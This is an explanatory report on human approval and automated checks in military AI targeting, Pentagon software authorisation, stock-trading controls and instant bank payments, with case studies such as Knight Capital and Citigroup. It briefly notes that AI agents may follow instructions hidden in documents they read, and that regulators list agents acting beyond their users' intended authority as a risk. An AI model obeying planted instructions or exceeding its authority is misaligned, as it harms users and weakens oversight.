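It also concerns an earlier kind of software, which picked out people and vehicles in drone video. Shabibi describes how that could go wrong, using the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said the three were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly found a vehicle but the commander misjudged who was in it.

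### A Chinese ship and a closer look

In another case during the Iran war, a late human check did work. In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report indicated that it was carrying nuclear weapons components. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the account to an 18 September CNN report that cited four anonymous sources.

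Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command put information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined open sources with secret intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to write up the findings as a standard intelligence report and sent it around the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and discovered that AI had helped write the report and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. One source said the report "almost started a war".

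The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. A report in the usual format looks as though a trained analyst has weighed the evidence, so it invites less doubt than a rough chatbot answer. The officials who stopped the operation asked where the claim came from and could still trace it. In Minab, anyone who asked the same question would have found an official database entry that looked credible.

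They also had time to ask, because a cargo ship at 15 knots covers about 360 nautical miles in a day and a few hours' delay would seldom have let it escape. It is still worrying that the check came when aircraft were already flying. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, officials told CNN that there is no single standard for checking AI-produced information. The next report may therefore not get a closer look. CNN could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

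### Automated re-checking

Since the strike on the school, the US military has increased both automated review and human checking. Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report of 22 September 2026. The software can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies, and help analysts judge whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. Centcom also uses more open-source information and has tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before it authorises a strike.

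A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new tools have already caught some anomalies, but nobody has said how many they caught, how many of those were real errors, or how many wrong targets they missed.

In principle, this is a good use of automation. A program can run the same search on every site on the list without getting tired. It can also start from evidence the human reviewers did not have, such as a public map, which would provide some of the independence missing in February.

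It should also produce better warnings than the ones commanders ignored. CNN's sources said the information on many targets was more than ten years old, so a warning based on age alone would have flagged a large part of the list. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sites are wrong, and 600 records are old, including those 10. The warning flags all 600 sites, but only one in 60 is wrong. Checking them at half an hour each takes 300 hours, and a commander in a hurry will be tempted to approve them all without checking.

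Now suppose, using invented figures, that a program compares each record with maps and recent images. It finds eight of the ten wrong sites and raises a false alarm on 2% of the sound ones. People would then have 28 flagged sites to check, more than a quarter of them wrong, and the work would take 14 hours. Two wrong sites would still get through, but 14 hours of checking would be hard to reject as too slow.

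The tools have limits that better software inside Maven won't remove. Maven cannot correct the military's official databases. If it flags a school and an analyst takes the site off one list, the old label stays in the database until somebody changes it, and the site may turn up on the next list. The Pentagon says Maven does not remove targets by itself. An officer still has to act on the flag, and officers had warnings before Minab too.

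Some defence officials and outside experts remain worried that wrong intelligence will lead to more deadly mistakes, according to the same summary. The habit that Bloomberg's sources described could lead to such mistakes. Before February, staff expected Maven to catch stale records, but it didn't. Now it catches some, so staff have more reason to rely on it and may check less carefully themselves. The Pentagon could measure this by adding known errors to practice lists and counting the errors that the software catches, those that staff catch, and those that both miss.

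## Software approval and data access in the Pentagon

The analyst who noticed that the building in Minab had changed recorded it in a tool with no link to the main target database. This is a strong example for people who want military data to move more freely. They also want new software to reach military networks sooner, because a senior official must approve it first, which can take more than half a year.

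### Who signs, and what they examine

The approval is called an *authorisation to operate* (ATO), and it rests on a federal law, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, follows the process through a realistic but invented case, in which a programme manager wants to give Air Force, Army and Navy units a commercial swarm of AI drones:

1. The manager looks for an authorising official, often a general or a civilian of equal rank, whose authority covers the mission. There is no central directory of these officials.
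2. She rates how sensitive the system's data is, which determines how strict the requirements are.
3. She selects security requirements, known as controls, from a catalogue of more than 1,000. Several hundred apply to most military systems.
4. The contractor puts the controls in place and collects evidence, such as scan results and written policies on who may log in.
5. An assessor has one or two weeks to read the documents, interview staff and check that the system matches its description.
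6. The official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. An outside firm can do the assessment, but only the government can issue the ATO.
7. Staff monitor the system afterwards. The approval lasts for up to three years.

The official approves a system, along with the people and procedures around it, for one mission. Another unit that wants the same software for a different purpose needs a new ATO, and a system that handles the most closely held intelligence also needs one from the intelligence agencies. Officials are supposed to reuse each other's assessments, a practice the Pentagon calls reciprocity. But in Carroll's case the Army official rejects the Air Force's paperwork, so the manager puts together a new package.

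All this work doesn't guarantee a good check. Carroll describes assessors who demand hardware documents that make no sense for a cloud system, and officials who take a tidy package as a sign that the system is secure. Some programmes look for an official who asks for less. There seems to be no published figure for the share of security flaws that ATO reviews catch, so nobody can say whether the review is worth the time and money it takes.

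### How long it takes

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have an official figure for approval times. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline data and found none.

Approval takes an average of 210 days across the federal government, according to an Agriculture Department official quoted in MeriTalk's *OMB, NIST Push Changes to Speed ATO Approvals Across Agencies*, though his department has managed two months in some cases. Some Army vendors waited six to eight months or longer, according to MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews*. Carroll also cites a cybersecurity firm whose survey of 20 federal projects found timelines of up to 36 months. These figures are hard to compare because programme managers count from the contract award, while officials count from the arrival of a complete package.

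Most of that time is probably waiting. If the assessor's two weeks are part of a 210-day approval, they make up about 7% of it, and an assessor who worked twice as fast would save one week. Carroll finds that newcomers lose a disproportionate share of the time before anyone examines their system, while they look for an official, apply for logins and try to learn what that official wants to see.

Officials are also overloaded. Carroll writes that one official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with a handful of staff. An official with 300 systems, each approved for three years at a time, would have 100 decisions a year and two and a half working days for each. Officials often grant only one year when they are unsure about a system or its funding, which leaves less time for each review. If they did this for every system, they would have 300 decisions a year and less than a day for each.

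An authorising official may have to answer for a breach but not for a delay, while the programme manager's superiors judge her on delivery. The official therefore worries about *L* in the earlier inequality and the manager about *D*, and neither has much reason to weigh one against the other.

Weapon programmes and cloud companies also contribute to the delay, along with the officials. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, reviewed five weapon programmes in 2021 and found that three had left cybersecurity process requirements out of their contracts at award, Carroll reports. Contractors then learned late what they had to provide. In 2024, agencies told the same office that cloud companies often handed in incomplete documents. Letteer, a former authorising official for the Marine Corps, and Sienkiewicz also say in *The ATO Bottleneck* (2026) that the slow pace is rarely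 one party's fault.

The delay can be dangerous. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that software had caused civilian deaths while fixes for known problems waited for an ATO. This is one person's belief rather than the finding of an investigation, but it is plausible, because people keep using the faulty version while the corrected one waits for approval.

### Need-to-know and zero trust

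People with a security clearance may read a document at that level only if they need it for their work. This rule, *need-to-know*, is least privilege applied to people. For example, a top-secret clearance doesn't entitle a logistics planner to read submarine patrol routes.

Least privilege works only if someone enforces it. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a junior airman who looked after computer systems at an intelligence unit in Massachusetts, for sharing secret documents in an online chat group. He had the clearance to read them, but his job didn't require him to.

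*Zero trust* builds the enforcement into the network. Software checks every request for data, including who is asking, from which device and for what. Older networks checked people when they logged in and made few checks after that. In 2022 the Pentagon set a goal of reaching a basic level of zero trust by the end of fiscal year 2027.

These checks take a fraction of a second, so least privilege doesn't have to be slow. The delay comes when someone needs data that the existing rules don't cover and has to persuade the office that owns it to grant access.

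### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth argued for speed in an AI strategy he signed on 9 January for the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The same memorandum ordered the "any lawful use" language at the centre of the Anthropic dispute.

He doesn't define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system does what people intend, and he doesn't estimate either risk. His statement is too broad. It is probably right about a program that summarises meeting notes, where a mistake does little harm, but the opposite may be true of a program that ranks targets, because a mistake there can do far more harm.

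Several provisions put the statement into practice:

- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not written into law. Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate includes obstacles to data sharing, ATOs, and testing and certification.
- The Chief Digital and AI Office is to speed up reciprocity between ATOs, and to arrange for the newest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release.
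- The same office can order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines.
- Anyone who refuses one of that office's data requests has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who can resolve it or take it to the deputy secretary.

The board could waive much of the department's own paperwork and testing, but it presumably can't abolish the ATO, because a law requires it. Need-to-know also formally remains, since users still need a clearance and a valid purpose.

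The bigger change is that an office that refuses to share data must now justify its decision to an under secretary whose job is to speed up AI, while an office that agrees has nothing to justify. Some refusals are no doubt territorial, and a deadline is a sensible remedy for those. But a busy official with good reason to refuse may find it easier to agree.

### Software Fast Track and Project Gatekeeper

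The Pentagon had started to speed up ATOs in April 2025, when Katie Arrington, then acting chief information officer, launched Software Fast Track (SWFT) and gave her office 90 days to write a plan. Carroll recounts that she said that year she was "blowing up the ATOs", but the approval step stayed. DoD CIO's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025) promises "Federal Government-led risk determinations", and the slides in Carpenter's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025) show an outside assessment followed by Pentagon approval and continuous monitoring. The government therefore still decides, but software prepares more of the evidence.

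One example of that evidence is a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program. A tool can compare the list with databases of known flaws and immediately flag an outdated component. Other tools could check whether documents support a company's claims, or monitor the software for changes after approval.

Industry supports the idea. DoD CIO's *SWFT RFI Combined Summary* covers 420 company responses to three requests for information. Among the companies that answered the request about security tools, 90% said they would supply a bill of materials and 96% said they would share their risk assessments. Many of these companies hope to sell to the Pentagon, so their support is not evidence that the tools work. A bill of materials lists a program's components, but it can't reveal a flaw that nobody has found yet. Companies that answered the request about AI warned that AI reviews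 can be hard to explain and depend on good data.

SWFT is becoming a permanent programme, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization*. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published how many systems it has approved this way, how long the approvals took, or how many flaws the automated checks missed. It also lacks a baseline, so even a short average approval time would be hard to interpret.

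The Army launched a related tool, Project Gatekeeper, on 23 October 2026. Companies can upload code to an isolated environment, where the system scans it for flaws, checks it against security requirements, lists what the developer needs to fix and drafts the standard documents. The Army says this cuts evaluation from months to minutes.

The time given in minutes is for the scan. MeriTalk describes the documents as helping officials make the ATO decision, so that decision still has to wait for an official. Gatekeeper may save more time by letting companies submit code before they have a contract (Lawrence, 2026, *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*), which might spare newcomers some of the early searching that Carroll describes.

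Army officials told Lawrence that they don't want to lower security requirements. But Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, hopes companies will get a "green check mark" within minutes. An overworked official who sees the check mark may sign off without considering what the scan can't assess, such as whether a drone swarm should have access to raw intelligence.

The Pentagon still requires human approval for some AI-written code. Under an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical for security or safety (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Surapani and colleagues recommend this kind of sorting by risk for AI agents.

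### Attackers who need only a day

Cyber defenders have a stronger case than most that human approval is too slow for their work. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker maintained by security researchers, on the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. According to the article, the average fell to one year around 2021 and one month in 2025, then fell past both one week and one day in 2026. The tracker's projection is one hour before the end of 2026 and one minute by 2028.

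The tracker's underlying data would be better evidence than a summary in an article that argues for more automation. The average also leaves out flaws with no observed exploitation, and the first attack anywhere in the world is rarely on a particular military network. But defenders can't know beforehand which flaws attackers will use, so they have to take the short times seriously.

Suppose an attack comes 24 hours after disclosure, and defenders need two hours to find the affected computers and six to install the fix:

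time budget = 24 − 2 − 6 = 16 hours

A person on duty can review a fix in 16 hours, but a queue of several months is far too slow. Carroll points out that a significant change to an approved system may need a new review, and that nobody has defined "significant" precisely. Managers can either install the fix and risk an objection, or wait and leave the flaw unpatched.

If the attack comes after one hour, removing the reviewer doesn't help either, because finding the computers and installing the fix still take eight hours. Defenders would first have to block the attack or disconnect the affected machines. Commanders could authorise software in advance to take either step, since both are quick and reversible.

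Installing fixes automatically everywhere is riskier. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Testing an update on a small group of machines first would take some of the 16 hours but could prevent most of that damage.

The Cipher Brief article accepts human decisions for routine work and says reviewers sometimes catch errors that AI misses, but it argues that against a fast and capable enemy, the review may be "the step that ensures we lose." MeriTalk reports that the Army is paying for a $2.6 million pilot of AI agents that would find and neutralise threats. The pilot may eventually provide some evidence on this.

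### One account, many databases

Wider data access makes a stolen account more useful to an intruder. The damage can grow faster than the number of databases, because facts that are harmless separately may reveal a secret together. If an account can read 100 databases instead of 10, the number of pairs an intruder can compare rises from 45 to 4,950.

AI agents increase this risk because they can search far more than a human spy has time to read. An attacker may not need to steal an account, since an agent may follow instructions hidden in a document it opens. Zero trust offers little protection if the rules allow the agent to read everything, because every request will pass the check.

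Carroll wants more automation and proposes agents that collect security assessments from across the government so that officials can reuse them. She warns, however, that this would put information about many systems' weaknesses in one place. She would try the agents on low-risk, unclassified systems first and permanently exclude nuclear command and control.

Minab is still a good argument for sharing data, but specifically for sharing one fact. A program could have alerted the people checking the target list to the analyst's note without giving any person or agent a copy of both databases.

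The other danger is that faster approval leaves too little testing. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but argue that the Pentagon hasn't built up its capacity to evaluate what it now lets in. In May 2026 the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks rose from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. Trump's June memorandum calls for reliable and controllable systems, but they note that it names no office to ensure this and directs no money to it.

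They also report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the strategy's priority projects and has said nothing about their status. Those demonstrations were supposed to show that moving faster had produced something useful.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that skipping tests can also slow adoption, because soldiers stop using a model when they don't know where it fails. The Pentagon could still test models within the 30-day deadline. In a hypothetical year when eight companies each release four models, and a team needs three weeks to test one, two teams could test all 32. The Pentagon would need more teams when releases bunch together or when a model has several very different uses, but at anything like this scale, testing would cost it little.

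## Pre-trade checks in electronic markets

Stock trading is faster than any of the military cases discussed so far, and firms have long traded without a person approving each order. They rely instead on automated checks with limits that people set in advance. These checks can stop a faulty program within a second if the firm sets tight limits and runs its orders through the checks. Two firms that had not done both, Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, lost more than $500 million between them.

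### Too many orders to approve

When a fund manager wants to buy $10 million of a company's shares, software usually splits this *parent order* into many small *child orders* and sends them over the day, because other traders would see one huge order and raise their prices. The manager approves only the parent order. Reviewing 5,000 child orders at eight seconds each, roughly the pace in Yan's experiment, would take one person 11 hours, but the US stock market is open for only six and a half.

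In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) noted that some trading programs could send more than 1,000 orders a second. If a reviewer spent eight seconds on each order, a single program sending 1,000 orders a second would need 8,000 reviewers.

A person who only watches such a program can also be too slow. In the SEC's example, a program malfunctions and keeps sending orders for 300 shares at $20 a share. By the time someone notices two minutes later, it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

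### What checks an order

Before an order leaves for the exchange, software compares it with several limits:

| Check | What it blocks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Orders far from the current price | A trader means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000 |
| Size | Orders above a maximum quantity or value | An order for $5 billion when the limit is $50 million |
| Credit or capital | Orders that would take a customer, or the firm itself, over a total | A customer with a $1 million limit and $950,000 of open orders tries to buy another $100,000 |
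| Duplicates | Repeats of an order within a short time | The same 300 shares, a thousand times in a second |
| Permission | Orders from people, or in securities, that the firm has not approved | A broker that may not trade options sends an options order |

The last resort is a *stop switch*, which blocks all new orders from a program, a desk or the whole firm, and usually cancels orders still waiting at the exchange. A person can press it, or software can trigger it when losses pass a set amount. Stopping has a drawback too, since a firm that has bought one share and was about to sell another to offset it is left with half a trade.

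These checks combine automated review with advance authorisation, and the permission check is a form of least privilege.

The limits are hard to set. Some fast traders legitimately send many near-identical orders, so the SEC accepts that a duplicate check may be more tolerant for them than for individual investors. For credit limits, the SEC wants brokers to count orders as they are sent, because a program can commit more money than the firm has before anyone adds up the completed trades. But in some strategies only a small share of orders trade, so brokers may discount open orders using a model of how many will go through. If one in ten usually does, $10 million of open orders might count as $1 million. The discount could be least accurate when a program malfunctions, which is when the limit matters most, because the program's orders may not follow the usual pattern.

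### The market access rule

Only brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, and each sends orders under its own identifier. By 2010, some brokers were lending that identifier to customers, such as hedge funds, whose orders went to the exchange without passing through the broker's systems. Traders called this "naked" access if nobody checked the orders on the way. One estimate put naked access at 38% of US share trading. The TRADE's *End of the naked trader* contrasts it with "filtered" access, in which the broker's checks add *latency*, or delay.

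The SEC banned naked access in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. Brokers must apply price, size, duplicate and credit checks automatically before an order reaches the exchange. They must keep direct control of the checks, because a customer who controlled them would be policing itself. Surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

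The SEC received 47 comment letters, and nearly all supported the proposal's aim. Goldman Sachs suggested counting completed trades instead of orders, so that the system would block further orders only after a customer had gone over the limit. The SEC refused because losses can build up too fast to wait for completed trades.

A committee of the American Bar Association warned that the rule would increase latency and make shares harder to trade across the market. It also expected some algorithmic trading firms to register as brokers to keep their strategies viable. Others feared that small firms would have to leave the market. The broker Wedbush, however, argued that checking every order would remove the speed advantage of trading without checks.

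In its reply, the SEC accepted that the rule would probably add latency, reduce trading and raise costs, and that it might limit some smaller firms. It judged the protection worth these drawbacks but did not quantify the delay. It also worried that, without the rule, competition might force cautious brokers to offer naked access to keep their customers.

The SEC's estimates for technology, legal work and compliance staff add up to about $113 million a year across all 1,375 affected brokers, after the initial set-up. Several brokers thought this far too low, and some put the technology alone at $1 million or more a year for a single firm.

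### What one microsecond costs

*SEC Seeks Ban on Unsupervised Access to Stock Market (Update2)*, a news story reposted on a traders' forum, gives an industry average at the time of about 125 microseconds (millionths of a second) for typical checks. Markets Media reports that specialised chips now do the required checks with almost no delay, but also raises the concern that firms will keep the checks simple to keep them fast.

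How much 125 microseconds matters depends on whether a firm takes part in trading races. Suppose the price of a share rises on one exchange while someone's offer to sell at the old price is still open on another. Fast firms race to buy at the old price, and the seller races to cancel the offer.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. They used messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, which let them identify the losers as well as the winners. Each of the largest British companies' stocks had about one race a minute, most commonly lasting 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

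Traders who leave offers open know they will sometimes be too slow to withdraw them when prices move, so they charge everyone slightly more. Researchers estimate that this costs roughly 0.005% of the value traded, or around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

Suppose a racing firm earns $100,000 a day from races, and its winning margins are spread evenly between 0 and 10 microseconds. If a check delays only this firm by one microsecond, it loses the tenth of its wins that had margins below one microsecond. This costs it $10,000 a day, or $2.5 million over 250 trading days. With a 125-microsecond delay, it would win almost no races.

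If the same check delays every racer by a microsecond, they finish in the same order and the cost is close to zero, which supports Wedbush's argument for checking everyone. Even when only one firm is slower, most of the $2.5 million goes to its rivals, so the market as a whole loses very little.

For the fund manager buying $10 million of shares, assume that the price typically moves by 2% in a day and that it follows a random walk, so that the typical move grows with the square root of time. A trading day has 23.4 billion microseconds:

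typical change in one microsecond = 2% × √(1 / 23.4 billion) ≈ 0.000013%

That is about $1.30 on $10 million. It is as likely to help the manager as to hurt, so the delay costs nothing on average. The researchers estimate that the races cost the manager about $500 on the same purchase.

Even a three-minute wait for a person to approve the parent order would typically change the price by only about $17,500, again in either direction. The wait would be more costly if the manager were trading on fresh news, because the price would tend to move against the manager in the meantime. Latency is therefore a serious objection for a few racing firms whose checks are slower than their rivals', but a weak one for most investors.

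### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router, the program that split parent orders into child orders, still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight's engineers moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when a parent order was complete, and did not retest the function. In 2012 they wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on.

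Starting on 27 July, a technician copied the new code to the router's servers but missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

On 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", starting at about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

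When trading began, the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

Senior staff saw trades accumulating in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop orders. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The router kept trading while staff looked for the fault. They then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

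Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have taken effect within the first second. A limit that tight might also have stopped sound orders, because the account held trades from other sources, but even a $50 million limit would have stopped the router after about 20 seconds. The eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute, so a supervisor who needed five minutes to be sure that something was wrong would have cost the firm about $50 million.

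Most of Knight's checks examined orders before they reached the router, and the 212 orders were sound at that point. The SEC pointed out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

The SEC also found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. The firm had several days to do that check, compared with seconds or less to check a child order. Human approval would have been easy and useful for the software release, but only an automatic limit could have worked on the orders.

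Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when it left test data running after a weekend drill. It fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could also send wrong orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight's 2012 trading loss was about four times the SEC's estimate of what the rule would cost all brokers in a year.

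### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed the figure into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, and created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, traces what happened to it:

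| What happened | Value |
|---|---|
| Two limits in the order system blocked part of the basket | $248 billion |
| The trading algorithm's own checks blocked seven more orders | about $7 billion |
| Further controls suspended 242 orders while the algorithm was selling | $163 billion |
| The algorithm sold shares on European exchanges | $1.4 billion |

That left roughly $25 billion of orders still active when the trader cancelled everything. The algorithm also limited the damage by spreading its sales over the day.

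Before any of this reached the market, a pop-up showed the trader 711 warning messages, with only the first 18 lines visible. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of large British financial firms, distinguishes two kinds of message. Sixty-five were *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 were *soft blocks*, which a trader can override, and the trader dismissed them all at once without scrolling down. Reading all 711 messages at three seconds each would have taken more than 35 minutes.

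A second pop-up then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, with a request to confirm the sale. This was more than 3,000 times the intended amount, but the trader clicked "OK". The approval step failed even though the trader could see the actual total and didn't have to decide within microseconds.

The trader entered the order at 8:56. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. While their algorithm was selling, Citigroup staff checked the news to find out why prices were moving. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10.

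Two monitoring teams could have stepped in sooner. One was covering for colleagues on leave and did not pass on any of the 284 alerts it received. The other used software that filtered out all but eight of its alerts. That team sent an email at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later.

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in total after a 30% discount for settling.

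### Limits that block and warnings that ask

A soft warning works only if the person who sees it pays attention, and that person can usually dismiss it with one click. At Citigroup, the person who made the mistake also dismissed the warnings and gave the final confirmation, so the check was not independent. A hard block doesn't depend on anyone's attention, so it works equally well on a public holiday and after hundreds of earlier warnings.

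But a hard block has to limit the right quantity. Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket, although the equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013. London did have a limit of $2 billion per stock, but a basket of 349 stocks could total almost $700 billion without exceeding it. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million per stock, which on its own would still let through a basket of $87 billion. A $1 billion limit on the whole basket would have stopped the mistaken order at once and still allowed one 17 times the size the trader intended.

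Blocks also become less useful when people loosen them and forget to tighten them again. Citigroup raised the threshold of one important control when markets became volatile at the start of the COVID pandemic, then failed to review whether it was still effective. The "always allow" button in coding agents creates the same problem.

Hard blocks can also stop sound orders, and attempts to get around them can go wrong. In 2018, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a Citigroup client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank. Citigroup planned to buy and sell the same number at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only that the purchase had been rejected, split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction. With no matching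 sale, the purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning. Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

The exchange's block worked as intended, but the staff who responded to it didn't know that the two orders belonged together. It would be safer to send a large blocked order back to someone who knows its purpose, and a basket worth billions easily justifies the time for a phone call.

Warnings are still useful when they are rare and a wrong click would do little harm. Citigroup might have helped the trader by grouping its 711 messages into one line that compared the basket with the desk's normal trades, though the trader also missed the $196 billion total in the last pop-up.

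### AI agents that place orders

The market access rule makes no exception for orders that an AI agent decides on. The SEC's 2025 *Federal Register 60-Day Notice*, published to renew the rule's record-keeping requirements, still describes the rule as covering any broker that gives "customers or other persons" access to an exchange. An agent's order should therefore have to meet the same limits as any other.

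The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises US brokers under the SEC, discusses AI agents in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025. The risks it lists include agents acting without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended. It suggests, but does not require, that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. It does not suggest keeping a human in the loop for every order.

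In September 2025, Britain's FCA said it did not plan extra regulations for AI and would rely on existing ones. Those include the rule Citigroup broke, which requires firms to have systems that prevent erroneous orders. After that case, the FCA (2024) told other firms to make sure their controls suited the speed and complexity of the markets.

Existing checks would catch an agent's mistyped number or repeated order, but they are much weaker against bad judgement. Suppose an agent misreads a news story and orders $5,000 of shares in the wrong company. The price is fair, the size is normal and the customer has the money, so the order passes every check. A list of permitted shares would help only if the company wasn't on it. A limit on total losses, like a spending limit on a shopping agent, would reduce the damage but not prevent the mistake.

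An agent built on a language model often takes seconds to reach a decision, so it cannot compete in races that last microseconds. One that makes only a few trades a day for a long-term investor could wait three minutes for approval at little cost. Under the same assumptions as before, the value of a $5,000 order would typically change by about $9 during that wait, as likely in the investor's favour as against.

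Checks on single orders also do little when many firms make the same mistake at once. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and react in the same way under stress. Each firm could stay within its own limits while their combined selling pushed prices down. Stopping such a fall would require market-wide measures, such as the trading pauses that US exchanges introduced for individual shares after prices fell more than 5% within minutes in May 2010.

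## Checks on instant bank payments

An instant bank payment takes a few seconds, which is too fast for a person to review it. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to deliver these payments within ten seconds. In October 2024, by contrast, Britain began allowing banks to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days.

The two rules are fairly easy to reconcile because they deal with different dangers. The EU removed a check for people under sanctions, but a bank can identify those customers long before they pay anyone. Britain wanted to stop scams, which a bank often can't detect until the victim tries to send the money.

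### Ten seconds from order to arrival

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) sets a ten-second limit that starts when the payer's bank receives the order. Within that time, the payer's bank must check that the order is valid, set the money aside and send the payment. The payee's bank must put the money in the payee's account and confirm this. If no confirmation arrives within the ten seconds, the payer's bank must restore the payer's account at once. These rules apply at all hours, every day of the year, and banks may not charge more for an instant payment than for an ordinary transfer.

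Instant euro payments had existed since 2017 under a voluntary scheme, but by early 2022 a third of the banks that handled euro transfers had not joined. Only about 11% of euro transfers were instant. The European Commission's impact assessment gave four reasons for the low uptake: banks saw little point in joining before others did, many charged high fees, customers worried about fraud and mistakes, and sanctions screening blocked too many payments.

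### Why screening rejected so many payments

When the EU freezes someone's assets, banks may not move that person's money or let anyone pay them. EU law did not tell banks how to make sure of this, and many screened every payment:

1. Software puts the names of the payer and the payee into a standard form, for example by removing accents and titles.
2. It compares them with every name and alias on the sanctions list and scores how similar they are.
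3. If a score passes a threshold, the software flags the payment.
4. A person compares other details, such as birth dates and addresses, and decides whether the customer is the person on the list.

The Russian name Сергей can appear in Latin letters as Sergei, Sergey or Serguei, so the software has to accept near matches, not just exact ones. It then also flags people whose names merely look alike, and a payment message usually contains no birth date to rule them out.

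Banks told the Commission that screening flagged between 0.4% and 9.4% of cross-border instant payments, and that as many as 99.8% of the alerts were false. At that rate, a reviewer would check 500 alerts to find one person under sanctions. Each percentage point of rejected payments meant about 150,000 that did not reach the payee, so the reported range corresponds to 60,000 to 1.4 million payments. These figures come from the banks, which had an interest in getting rid of the check. The wide range also suggests that some banks used much looser matching than others.

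For ordinary transfers, the figure was close to zero, presumably because a bank had time to clear a false alert before the payment was due. With an instant payment it does not. Suppose the automatic steps take three seconds:

time budget = 10 − 3 = 7 seconds

Seven seconds is slightly less than people in Yan's experiment spent on each approval. In that time, a reviewer would have to open the alert, look up a birth date that only the other bank may have, and make a decision. Someone would also have to be on duty at three o'clock on a Sunday morning. A three-minute review would take 18 times as long as the limit for the whole payment.

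Banks therefore rejected flagged payments, or sent them later as ordinary transfers. This kept sanctioned people from getting money, but nearly all the customers affected had done nothing wrong. Some banks said the rejections were one reason they put off offering instant cross-border payments. At the top of the reported range, about one payment in eleven would fail, which is too many for shops to rely on instant payments.

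### Screening customers instead

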